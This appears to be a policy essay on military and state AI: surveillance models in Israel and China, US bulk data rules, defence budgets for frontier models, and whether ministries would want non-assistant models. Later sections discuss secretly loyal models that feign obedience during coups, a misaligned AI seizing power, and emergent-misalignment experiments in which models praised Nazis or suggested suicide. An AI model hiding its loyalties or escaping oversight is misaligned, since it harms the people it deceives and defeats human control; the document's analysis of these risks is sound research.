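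One source said the training data amounted to 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance of Palestinians. The Jerusalem Post reports that the intercepts also included Lebanese dialects. The total is roughly a thousand times as much text as Park and colleagues took from military manuals and other defence documents, but far less than the trillions of words used to train frontier models.

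Most of the calls had no intelligence value. One source gave the example of a person phoning to say they are waiting outside the school, and called such conversations "gold" for training. Training needs huge amounts of ordinary speech, and very little spoken Arabic is written down online. Most of the people whose calls were used were therefore not suspects. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was using their private conversations to build a tool that could later help cast suspicion on people, an objection that would apply even if the model never made a mistake.

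The sources expected officers to ask the model about particular people, for example whether two of them had ever met. If it mainly answers such questions, it is a specialised assistant. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had since deployed it. The army declined to answer their specific questions, saying the information was sensitive. It said only that professionals lead a rigorous process for any use of technology, to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

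In the West Bank, Unit 8200 already uses smaller language models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and pick out people who express anger at the occupation. One model scans for words that suggest "troublemaking", and the army has also used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid. Commanders who know no Arabic can now read the intercepts themselves and choose whom to arrest, which worried the sources more than the models' accuracy did. One source said people are sometimes arrested just because a division commander "wants 100 arrests per month". Several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be renewed and requires no charge or trial. All of this comes from anonymous insiders, but if they are right, the smaller models have so far affected far more people than the large one.

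### What Chinese police have bought, and what they say they have

The strongest evidence from China concerns cameras and biometrics. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) examines surveillance purchases in Tibet, the Uyghur region, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Local police bureaus were the main buyers, and they were buying biometric systems that use AI. Kondi's records number more than 300,000, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026).

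Language models are a newer addition. A Financial Times investigation, summarised by AI Directory, found local governments buying and deploying camera systems that let police search video by typing a description and that send alerts about certain behaviour. The investigation drew on more than a dozen procurement documents and people familiar with the contracts.

It's harder to know what police do with DeepSeek. Many local bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted it, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. One county force in Gansu province said its system could analyse suspects' movements and their vehicles' features. But Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and sellers have reasons to exaggerate. The Jamestown Foundation describes most police uses as pilots and says that DeepSeek mostly drafts documents.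 This seems plausible, although the book the foundation cites there came out in 2024, before the announcements.

The city of Xiamen published a wish list of more than 100 ideas for using AI, with contact details for each. Most are harmless, such as catching errors in paperwork, but several concern surveillance, according to CSET.

AI companies can also see what security officials ask their chatbots for. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, but did not define "high-risk". A detector that was 99% accurate would wrongly flag about 120,000 people if it screened all of China's roughly 12 million Uyghurs. OpenAI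 could not confirm that anyone had used either system, and neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring itself.

In a later case that was closer to a working operation, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on online campaigns against government critics. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and the use of AI to monitor and profile people. They also said local teams had experimented with DeepSeek, Qwen and YOLOv8, a program that detects objects in images. OpenAI found online traces of several of the campaigns but couldn't confirm which models the teams used. The user had less reason to exaggerate than a company selling a product, but may still have wanted to impress a superior.

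The best-documented system that scores people is probably Shanghai's 206 System, which the company iFlyTek built and the city launched in 2019. One of its functions is to estimate how dangerous a suspect is to society, which helps officials decide on arrests and suspended sentences. Two academics with inside access, whose work Ryan and colleagues cite, found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. It was trained on past cases, so its estimates may reflect whom officials used to lock up as much as who was dangerous. Defence lawyers can't check the estimates because prosecutors don't show them the data or the accuracy figures.

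### Models for languages that don't pay

Commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek, handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because too few customers speak these languages, so the state pays for models that support them. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of the laboratory's stated goals is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" to track topics and moods online and give early warning.

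Here a government is clearly paying for a model that the market would not fund, which slightly weakens the economic objection to Bostrom's thesis. But the state is adding a language, and a model that works in Tibetan and summarises posts for a censor is still a specialised assistant.

The platform was a goal when Ryan and colleagues wrote, and progress may be slow. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, describe tests in which models, when asked, still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian that Chinese law forbids. They conclude that the state has made progress with minority languages, but this progress isn't reaching commercial models. The laboratory's own models could be better, but outsiders can't easily test them.

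### Bought data and the meaning of "surveillance"

Much less is public about what data American agencies analyse with their models. The CIA has a tool similar to ChatGPT for analysing open-source information, according to +972 Magazine. The best evidence about purchased data is what the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the government wanted to collect and analyse unclassified commercial data on Americans in bulk, including their locations and web browsing. This shows that officials wanted permission to do so, but not that they have a system doing it.

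Data brokers collect such records, largely from phone apps, and sell them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. An agency that buys similar records from a broker doesn't compel anyone to hand them over, so it can argue that the ruling doesn't apply. Critics, including the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, call this the "data broker loophole".

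The dispute affects what Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on domestic surveillance cover. An official who considers buying data to be ordinary procurement rather than surveillance could accept those limits and still use a model to analyze all the data the agency had bought.

The Pentagon's own precautions suggest how revealing commercial location data is. In September 2026, US military officials said they had turned off advertising trackers on a range of phones and computers, after reports that somebody had used such data to target American forces in the Middle East (Satter, 2026, *Exclusive-US military turns off ad trackers on devices amid Middle East targeting reports*). If a buyer can use this data to find a soldier, buying the same data about civilians seems to amount to watching them.

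Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies inevitably also collected the messages of Americans in touch with those foreigners, and they claim the right to search those messages without a warrant. Goitein (2026) reminded Congress that it had passed the Act in 1978 to protect Americans' rights, after revelations that the government had spied on civil rights activists and political opponents. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under existing court certifications may continue until March 2027, according to ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check*.

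Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models erode the safeguards for Americans in Section 702 data. For example, special rules apply when an analyst searches for a particular American, but they might not apply if the analyst asks a model which people in last month's intercepts seem worried about sanctions and it returns an American's name. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a law review article, examines how search engines built on language models would work with Section 702 data. Scott also relays a suggestion in the New Yorker that Anthropic had no objection to its models analysing this data.

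### When an assistant does the scoring

An officer can use a capable AI assistant to score a population without training a detector or changing the assistant's training objective. A short program could give the assistant the records of each person in the city in turn and ask how likely that person is to be a militant. Teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge paid about four cents per query, and at that price scoring a million people would cost about $40,000. The base-rate problem would be just as bad as with a trained detector, and the assistant's explanations might make its mistakes more persuasive.

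Sayedoff recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, his colleagues imagined AI agents that would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. Training a model directly to do this would require rewarding correct predictions, and attacks are too rare to provide that reward often. Arrests are plentiful, but the army itself decides whom to arrest. If the model were rewarded for arrests and the army detained 60 of every 100 people it named, it would score 60 whether or not any of them had planned an attack, and it would learn to name people the army was willing to detain.

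## Could a defence budget pay for a frontier model of its own?

The AI systems that armed forces train themselves are mostly small, and the larger ones usually start from a model that somebody else paid for. A defence ministry that wanted a frontier model with an unusual objective would have to fund it if no company would supply one. The US defence budget is easily large enough to cover this, because one frontier training run probably costs less than a thousandth of a year's military spending. But the Pentagon would first have to get the money from Congress, and then compete with AI companies for chips, power and researchers.

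### From a request to a signed contract

The American military budget starts with the president's request to Congress. The armed services committees write an authorisation act, which permits programmes and suggests amounts but provides no money. The appropriations committees write a separate bill that gives the Pentagon legal power to commit funds. The Pentagon then commits them by signing contracts, and pays as the contractors deliver. An amount can shrink at any of these stages, so a request is evidence of what officials want but may exceed what they spend.

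The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, about 242 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

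Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that the prospects for such a bill were already poor, with elections due in November. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said officials had put fast-changing technology in the reconciliation request partly because they would have more freedom over when to spend the money.

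By June, Senate appropriators were openly doubtful (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, responded that if the bill failed, the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect funding for its cheap drones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). The Pentagon can evidently rearrange its priorities for a technology it badly wants, and it could do the same for a frontier model.

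*House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (Insinna, 2026) covered the first of the two spending bills in June. By August, three of the four House and Senate committees had finished their versions (McDougall, 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*). The Senate appropriators followed in November with a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion. It includes an extra $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the military services (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). If the committee also kept the $1 billion from the ordinary request, DAWG's work would get about $4 billion, roughly 18 times the previous year's money but only 7% of what the Pentagon asked for.

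Even the $3 billion isn't final. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is a draft dated November 15, and both chambers and the president still have to agree on a text. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, and when Congress is late it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps most programmes near the previous year's level and generally forbids new ones. Under such a resolution, DAWG would get about $225.9 million a year.

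Reconciliation money would also have been an awkward way to pay for a long project. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that continuing resolutions don't extend such money, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous batch almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee was mainly worried about missiles, but the point applies at least as well to AI. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to reserve computing capacity years ahead, and a single large payment wouldn't support that.

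Very little of the DAWG request seems to be for a frontier model. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion would cover all unmanned efforts, including buying, operating and maintaining the machines and training people to use them, over up to five years. In DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, Hurst says the wider total of more than $70 billion for drones and defences against them is "all going into existing systems and technologies". Neither account gives a separate figure for AI. If 5% of DAWG's request went to AI software, which is only a guess, that would be about $2.7 billion. Most of it would probably pay for programs that fly and coordinate drones. These programs have to run on cheap hardware and are very different from a frontier model.

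### What one training run costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run from the amount of arithmetic it needs:

cost = operations / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's speed is the maximum number of operations it can do per second, and its utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Suppose a training run needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip with a speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 25% utilisation does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the run takes about 337 million chip-hours. With 100,000 chips it would last 20 weeks, and at $2 per chip-hour it would cost about $670 million.

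The real figures seem to be similar. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, based on the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. That is about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Frontier companies publish little about their runs, so all these estimates could be far from the true costs.

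The final training run also uses only a minority of the computing that goes into a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The share spent on final runs was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. If a ministry's final run cost $1 billion and accounted for a tenth of its spending on research computing, the whole effort would cost about $10 billion before salaries.

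| Item | Cost ($ billion) | Share of a $1.1 trillion defence bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four 2025 agreements at their ceilings, per year | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| One final training run | 0.3 to 1 | 0.03 to 0.09% |
| All research computing behind a $1 billion run | about 10 | 0.9% |
| Building a one-gigawatt AI data centre | 38 | 3.5% |
| OpenAI's commitment for computing in 2026 | about 50 | 4.5% |
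| The DAWG request for fiscal 2027 | 54.6 | 5% |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2026 | about 740 | 67% |

The data centre figure comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the OpenAI commitment from Epoch AI's work on who uses AI chips, and the capital spending from Fortune's reporting in October 2026. The four agreements are small by comparison. Even if the Pentagon paid out all $800 million, the money would cover about a week of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026. But the DAWG request was larger than OpenAI's computing commitment for the year, so the Pentagon has already asked Congress for money on the scale of a frontier lab, though mostly to spend on drones.

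A $10 billion research effort would be no larger than some programmes already in the budget. The Senate bill provides $14 billion for the F-35 fighter alone, counting purchases, upkeep and development. But the ministry would have to keep building new models, because a model from 2026 won't be at the frontier for long. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If a ministry had to match that growth from $10 billion, it would need $40 billion the next year and $160 billion the year after. The growth may well slow before then, since the companies would also struggle to pay for it.

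The companies' customers help pay for their models. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculated from Anthropic's prospectus for investors that the company earned a little over two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. By that reckoning, it reached the frontier using only about $10 billion of its investors' money. A secret military model would have no paying civilian users, so taxpayers would have to cover the full cost. This seems to be the best financial argument for the Pentagon's "commercial-first" approach, in which civilian customers such as lawyers and programmers pay for most of the development of a model that the armed forces also use.

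### Chips, power and people

A ministry with $10 billion still couldn't start at once, because AI companies have reserved much of what chip factories will make next. OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s (an older NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a unit), according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's agreements include capacity that starts only between 2028 and 2031, and its prospectus still lists a shortage of computing as a serious risk. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company bought extra capacity in the third quarter of 2026 under short-term deals, which cost "significantly more" than long ones and were the main reason it slipped into an operating loss. A ministry that needed capacity quickly would presumably pay the same premium.

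Governments have one advantage over other buyers. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the president put defence orders ahead of commercial ones. The Pentagon could use it to take chips that a company had booked. Doing so would slow down the companies that supply its own staff with AI assistants, so officials would need to be very confident in the government's model.

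Energy made up only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, according to a 2024 study by Epoch AI, but it is hard to find a site where a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is available. The government owns plenty of land, and in July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres, though it planned for private companies to build them. A model trained on secret material would also need a data centre with guards, security-cleared staff and no outside connections, and few data centres that large were designed that way.

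Researchers may be the hardest input to buy. Epoch AI estimated that staff account for 29 to 49% of development costs and hardware for 47 to 67%. Most federal employees can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, and AI companies can pay many times that. Anthropic has revenue of about $14 million per employee. In one quarter it recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, more than twice the combined ceiling of the four Pentagon agreements.

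The government could get around the pay limit by hiring a private contractor to run an AI laboratory. Contractors already run the nuclear weapons laboratories and set staff salaries themselves. But many AI researchers are foreign citizens who would struggle to get a security clearance, and others wouldn't want the work, as Google found when its employees protested against Project Maven. It might be easier to persuade fifty good people to adapt a finished model than to recruit the many hundreds needed to build one.

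Secret records would help a ministry build a specialised assistant, but it would pretrain a model on much the same public text as everyone else. It would also lack the practice problems and user feedback that AI companies have built up over several years.

The ministry could avoid most of these shortages by buying or licensing a company's pretrained model and doing only the later training itself. No frontier company is known to have sold a model for this purpose, so there is no public price. A company's willingness to sell would matter more than the size of the defence budget.

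### What the government is planning to build

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, contains the clearest public plan for state computing. It gave the president's science adviser and the budget office 90 days, until early September, to draw up a roadmap for providing security agencies with enough computing. The roadmap should include high-security "advanced AI computing facilities" and a test range for national security uses of AI. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the roadmap.

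The facilities are to support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". That could mean training new models or, just as easily, running purchased ones for many analysts. The plan is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it is at an even earlier stage than the DAWG request, which included a figure.

Other parts of the memorandum suggest that officials mostly expect to buy AI. Agencies are required to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and may develop their own only where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. They must also bring in new models from several vendors faster. The memorandum directs agencies to use special pay rules for staff and sets up a reserve of outside experts. The reserve could help to test a model or respond to an emergency, but it is a poor substitute for a team that works on one model full time. Still, the exception for unsuitable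 commercial products is broad enough to let the government build its own frontier model if Congress paid for it.

The June memorandum also gives the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme, the task of applying AI to national security missions with private partners. The president launched the programme in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train models on them and use AI agents to speed up research.

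Genesis has more computing power behind it than anything the Pentagon is known to own. In October 2025 Argonne National Laboratory announced plans for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips. Each chip does a little over twice the work of an H100, so Solstice would have about a seventh of the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. In the worked example above, 100,000 slower chips finished the run in 20 weeks. Solstice could therefore probably complete the final run for a model close to the 2025 frontier if scientists gave up the machine for several months, but it couldn't also do the experiments, which take nine-tenths of the computing.

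Some Genesis models may have non-assistant objectives by the test used for the three grades. A model that learns to predict how a metal behaves under extreme pressure is rewarded for matching an experiment or a simulation, regardless of what a user asks. Such a model could be valuable to people who look after nuclear warheads, but it would be about as narrow as a face matcher. The laboratories have turned to companies for models with general ability. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

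### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government go much further and develop AI at least as capable as people in every field. It called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The order that launched the Genesis Mission also compares that mission to the Manhattan Project.

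The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American national income in its most expensive year. The Senate committee puts its defence bill at 3.22% of national income today, which implies an economy of about $33 trillion. Spending 0.4% of that would come to around $130 billion a year, which is about 12% of the defence bill and more than OpenAI and Anthropic together were spending on computing in 2026. Congress could find that money if it regarded AI as it regarded the bomb in 1944. The $3 billion that the Senate committee found for DAWG suggests that, for now, it doesn't, since the office's drones had far more visible uses in the wars of 2026 than a frontier model did.

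The comparison with the bomb also has a weakness. No company sold uranium bombs in 1942, so a state that wanted one had to make it, whereas several companies are already spending their own money competing to build the most capable AI. The commission seems to have recognised this, because it proposed long government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Such a programme would speed up the existing labs, and they would have little reason to stop training assistants unless the contracts required it.

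Supporters can reply that the state would gain things the market doesn't provide, such as tight security and control over who uses the model. These are good reasons, and they would become stronger if companies kept refusing military terms as Anthropic did. The best-known objection is that a rival country would not let the United States build a decisive advantage unopposed, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The rival could see the data centres from space and would be tempted to sabotage them. A private race for superhuman AI would carry the same risk, so the objection applies more to the project's speed and aim than to state ownership, although an official project would be a clearer provocation.

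### The precedent of Strategic Computing

The Pentagon has tried to advance AI through large-scale funding before. In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because Japan had announced an ambitious computing programme. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. It wanted faster chips, new kinds of computer and AI software to advance together, and chose three military applications to drive that progress: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle.

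*Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes the results. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road near Denver for about a kilometre at walking pace. It got faster but remained far from usable for the Army, and DARPA ended the project before the end of the decade. Much of the AI software consisted of rules that programmers wrote by hand from interviews with experts, and it tended to fail on cases the rules didn't cover. In 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office, Jacob Schwartz, doubted that this approach would lead to intelligence and cut its funding heavily. The initiative never produced the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for.

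The armed forces still got useful components and a logistics tool from DARPA's spending. The money helped to develop parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, and modern AI depends on the same idea. AI planning software that grew out of DARPA's research in those years also helped the military schedule transport in the 1991 Gulf War.

Strategic Computing failed largely because nobody in 1983 knew how to build intelligent machines. A working method now exists, so the precedent is a weak guide to whether a state-run project would succeed technically. It is a better guide to the political difficulties of a long programme, which had to survive changes of director, annual budgets and armed services impatient for equipment. One sceptical official could redirect a large part of it.

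DARPA also had a far stronger position in the field then. It was one of the main funders of American AI research, and spending $100 million a year made it an important customer for the most advanced computers. An equivalent effort today would have to compete with four companies that are investing about $740 billion in a year.

### Reaching last year's frontier

A poorer buyer benefits from waiting. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. At that rate, a workload that costs a ministry $1 million this year would cost about $77,000 next year.

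In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given ability fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. The newest models typically use more computing on each question, so an agency that always wants the best one may pay more even as older abilities get cheaper.

Both studies measure the cost of using a model, and the cost of training one may not fall as quickly. But developers behind the frontier also save on training, because they can learn from published methods, skip experiments that others have already tried and train their models on a leading model's answers. Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to develop this year, that matching it will cost a third as much next year, and that next year's best model will cost $4 billion. A ministry that waits a year could match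 this year's model for about $330 million, but matching next year's best would cost twelve times as much. These numbers are invented, though the fourfold rise is in line with Anthropic's spending.

How much the delay matters depends on the job. An assistant that summarises intelligence reports is nearly as useful a year late. In cyber operations, a year's delay could make the project pointless, because defenders would be using newer models to find and repair the flaws that the older one could exploit. A planning system trained to win simulated campaigns would be somewhere in between, and might not need to match the current frontier if the enemy had nothing comparable.

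A state programme of a few billion dollars would change far more in China than in the United States. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $220 million on research computing in the year or so before going public. Beijing can also direct firms in ways that Washington mostly can't. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work, and officials could tell several companies to pool their chips and staff without needing approval from an appropriations committee.

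Chips would probably limit such a project more than money would, because American export controls restrict what Chinese firms can buy. Giving the available chips to one military project would also take them away from the companies whose open models the PLA already uses at almost no cost. There is no public evidence that the PLA is paying for a frontier model of its own.

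## Would a defence ministry want a frontier model that is not an assistant?

A defence ministry that could afford its own frontier model would still need a reason to train it for something other than serving its users. The usual reasons are that no user is available on some missions and that rivals might build such a model first.

### Missions without a user, rivals without limits

Suppose a navy wants an uncrewed submarine to follow an enemy missile submarine for 90 days. Any radio message could reveal its position, so nobody can tell it what to do when it loses the trail or a fishing fleet gets in the way. The navy could put an AI assistant on board with long written orders. But the navy might get better results by training a model on thousands of simulated patrols and rewarding it for every hour it keeps track of the enemy submarine. That model would be trained to track submarines rather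 than to be an assistant.

But the navy would want its submarine back if a ceasefire came on day 40. An assistant would treat the recall as a new instruction, whereas a model rewarded only for staying in contact would have no reason to turn round unless the navy had also simulated recalls and rewarded the model for obeying them. Each such reward makes the model more like an assistant, so the mission is a weaker argument for an unusual objective than it first seems.

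Nuclear deterrence may be a better case, because a state can benefit if its enemies believe that nobody could call off its retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering a nuclear counterattack after a first strike had killed the leadership. Its designers had an unusually strong reason to take people out of the decision, and they considered making the system fully automatic, but by most accounts they left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

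Rivalry puts every state under pressure to adopt military AI quickly. An air force that lets software approve targets can strike in seconds while its opponent takes minutes, and neither side can see what the other has permitted. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) attributes the tight deadlines in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 to competition with China. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

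This argument is strong, but it mostly explains why states would remove delays. Letting a model approve targets means changing its permissions, and an ordinary assistant could do the approving. For rivalry to produce models with distant goals, models trained purely to win would also have to fight better than assistants told to win. That was true of dogfighting, a narrow task scored by a simulator, but nobody has shown it for a frontier model running a military campaign.

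Secrecy leaves fewer people who could object to a strange objective, though it doesn't make anyone want one. Google's employees could protest against Project Maven only because they had heard of it. Memorandum 11 calls for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", and few outsiders could check a model that agencies trained under such rules.

### Military AI that is loyal to a few people

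A head of state or a general may want things that the ministry as an institution doesn't. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a very small group seize power by replacing the many people whose cooperation a coup has always needed. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader whose drones and planning systems obeyed only him would not have to worry about such a refusal.

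A leader could openly order developers to build systems loyal to him, or a few insiders could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve the army. If that model helped to build its successors, they might inherit its loyalty.

An openly loyal model would still be an assistant, because its training would reward doing what one particular user asked. A secretly loyal one is harder to classify. It would do what a colonel asked on most days, since refusing would expose it, but it would ignore the colonel during a coup. The three grades are therefore little help in judging this danger, and a model with an ordinary training objective can still be disastrous if the wrong person is its only user.

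One reader replied to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that someone plotting a coup with AI would also make it easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the system with the takeover and couldn't easily have people watch it. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups often accept very large risks.

### Why commanders would rather have obedience

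A commander needs to know what a unit will do before building a plan around it, and armies work hard to make soldiers predictable. A model with its own fixed aim would undermine that predictability, even if it fought well.

US policy mostly calls for the same thing. The White House memorandum requires security agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct its operation. The memorandum also calls for the new version of the autonomous weapons directive to favour systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Alongside the other three requirements, steerability (shaping a system towards given objectives) reads more like a demand for control, though it could also suit a buyer who wanted a fixed aim.

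The preferences of suppliers and users also suggest that a ministry would want an assistant. FitzGerald and colleagues, who sell military models, write that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question, which amounts to asking for a more compliant assistant. Kane and Chaudhry warn that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and then bypass it in the field. Operators would probably soon distrust and bypass a model that sometimes put its own objective before an order.

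Kane and Chaudhry also complain that the memorandum named no office to check that AI is reliable and controllable, and directed no money to that work. The complaint about money is fair, but the one about responsibility is a little too strong, because the memorandum gave the Pentagon (acting through the NSA's director) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Official policy can also differ from practice, and the classified annex may say something else. Still, in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded the same assistant with fewer conditions.

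### Is an obedient model still close to an assistant?

A model that never refuses has an assistant's goal of being helpful but not its goal of avoiding serious harm. It is only partly honest, because it would lie to anyone its commander told it to deceive.

| Situation | Commercial assistant | Fully obedient model | Model trained only to win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An officer asks for a plan to destroy a bridge | May refuse | Plans it | Destroys the bridge if that helps it win |
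| An officer orders an attack on a working hospital | Refuses | Plans it | Attacks if that helps it win |
| An officer orders it to stop while it is winning | Stops | Stops | Has no trained reason to stop |
| An officer asks whether the attack failed | Should answer honestly | Answers honestly if that is what he wants | Answers in whatever way helps it win |

These are the behaviours that each kind of training aims for, and real models will sometimes depart from them. The obedient model's reward is close to an assistant's, because it depends entirely on what the user asked for. The obedient model is as dangerous to the people in the hospital as a model trained to win, at least while the officer wants them dead, but someone can order it to stop, unlike the model trained to win.

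OpenAI has built obedient models for its own research. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed examples of refusals from its training data and then rewarded it for answering every request. On 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour, 7% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. These answers came from a few narrow areas, and the model showed no general malice.

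One of those areas was alarming, though, because the model sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't mentioned it. OpenAI had not known about this before, and the researchers think it was probably a side effect of the helpful-only training. So obedience seems fairly close to an assistant's goals, but a buyer who trains for it may also get behaviour that nobody wanted.

### Bad code and bad character

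The best-known example of such a side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When asked about things other than code, the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a wish to harm people.

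The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original 20% came from eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

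Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. The helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the version with safety training. For a military buyer, this suggests that a model without refusals may have less protection against a badly designed reward.

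Later replications disagree about how common the problem is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two became misaligned both times, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and three others did so once. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four large models, including one with 397 billion parameters, and alignment fell in all of them. Small models can also become misaligned when trained on other kinds of bad data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 gave misaligned answers over 40% of the time after training on wrong advice, compared with under 5% before.

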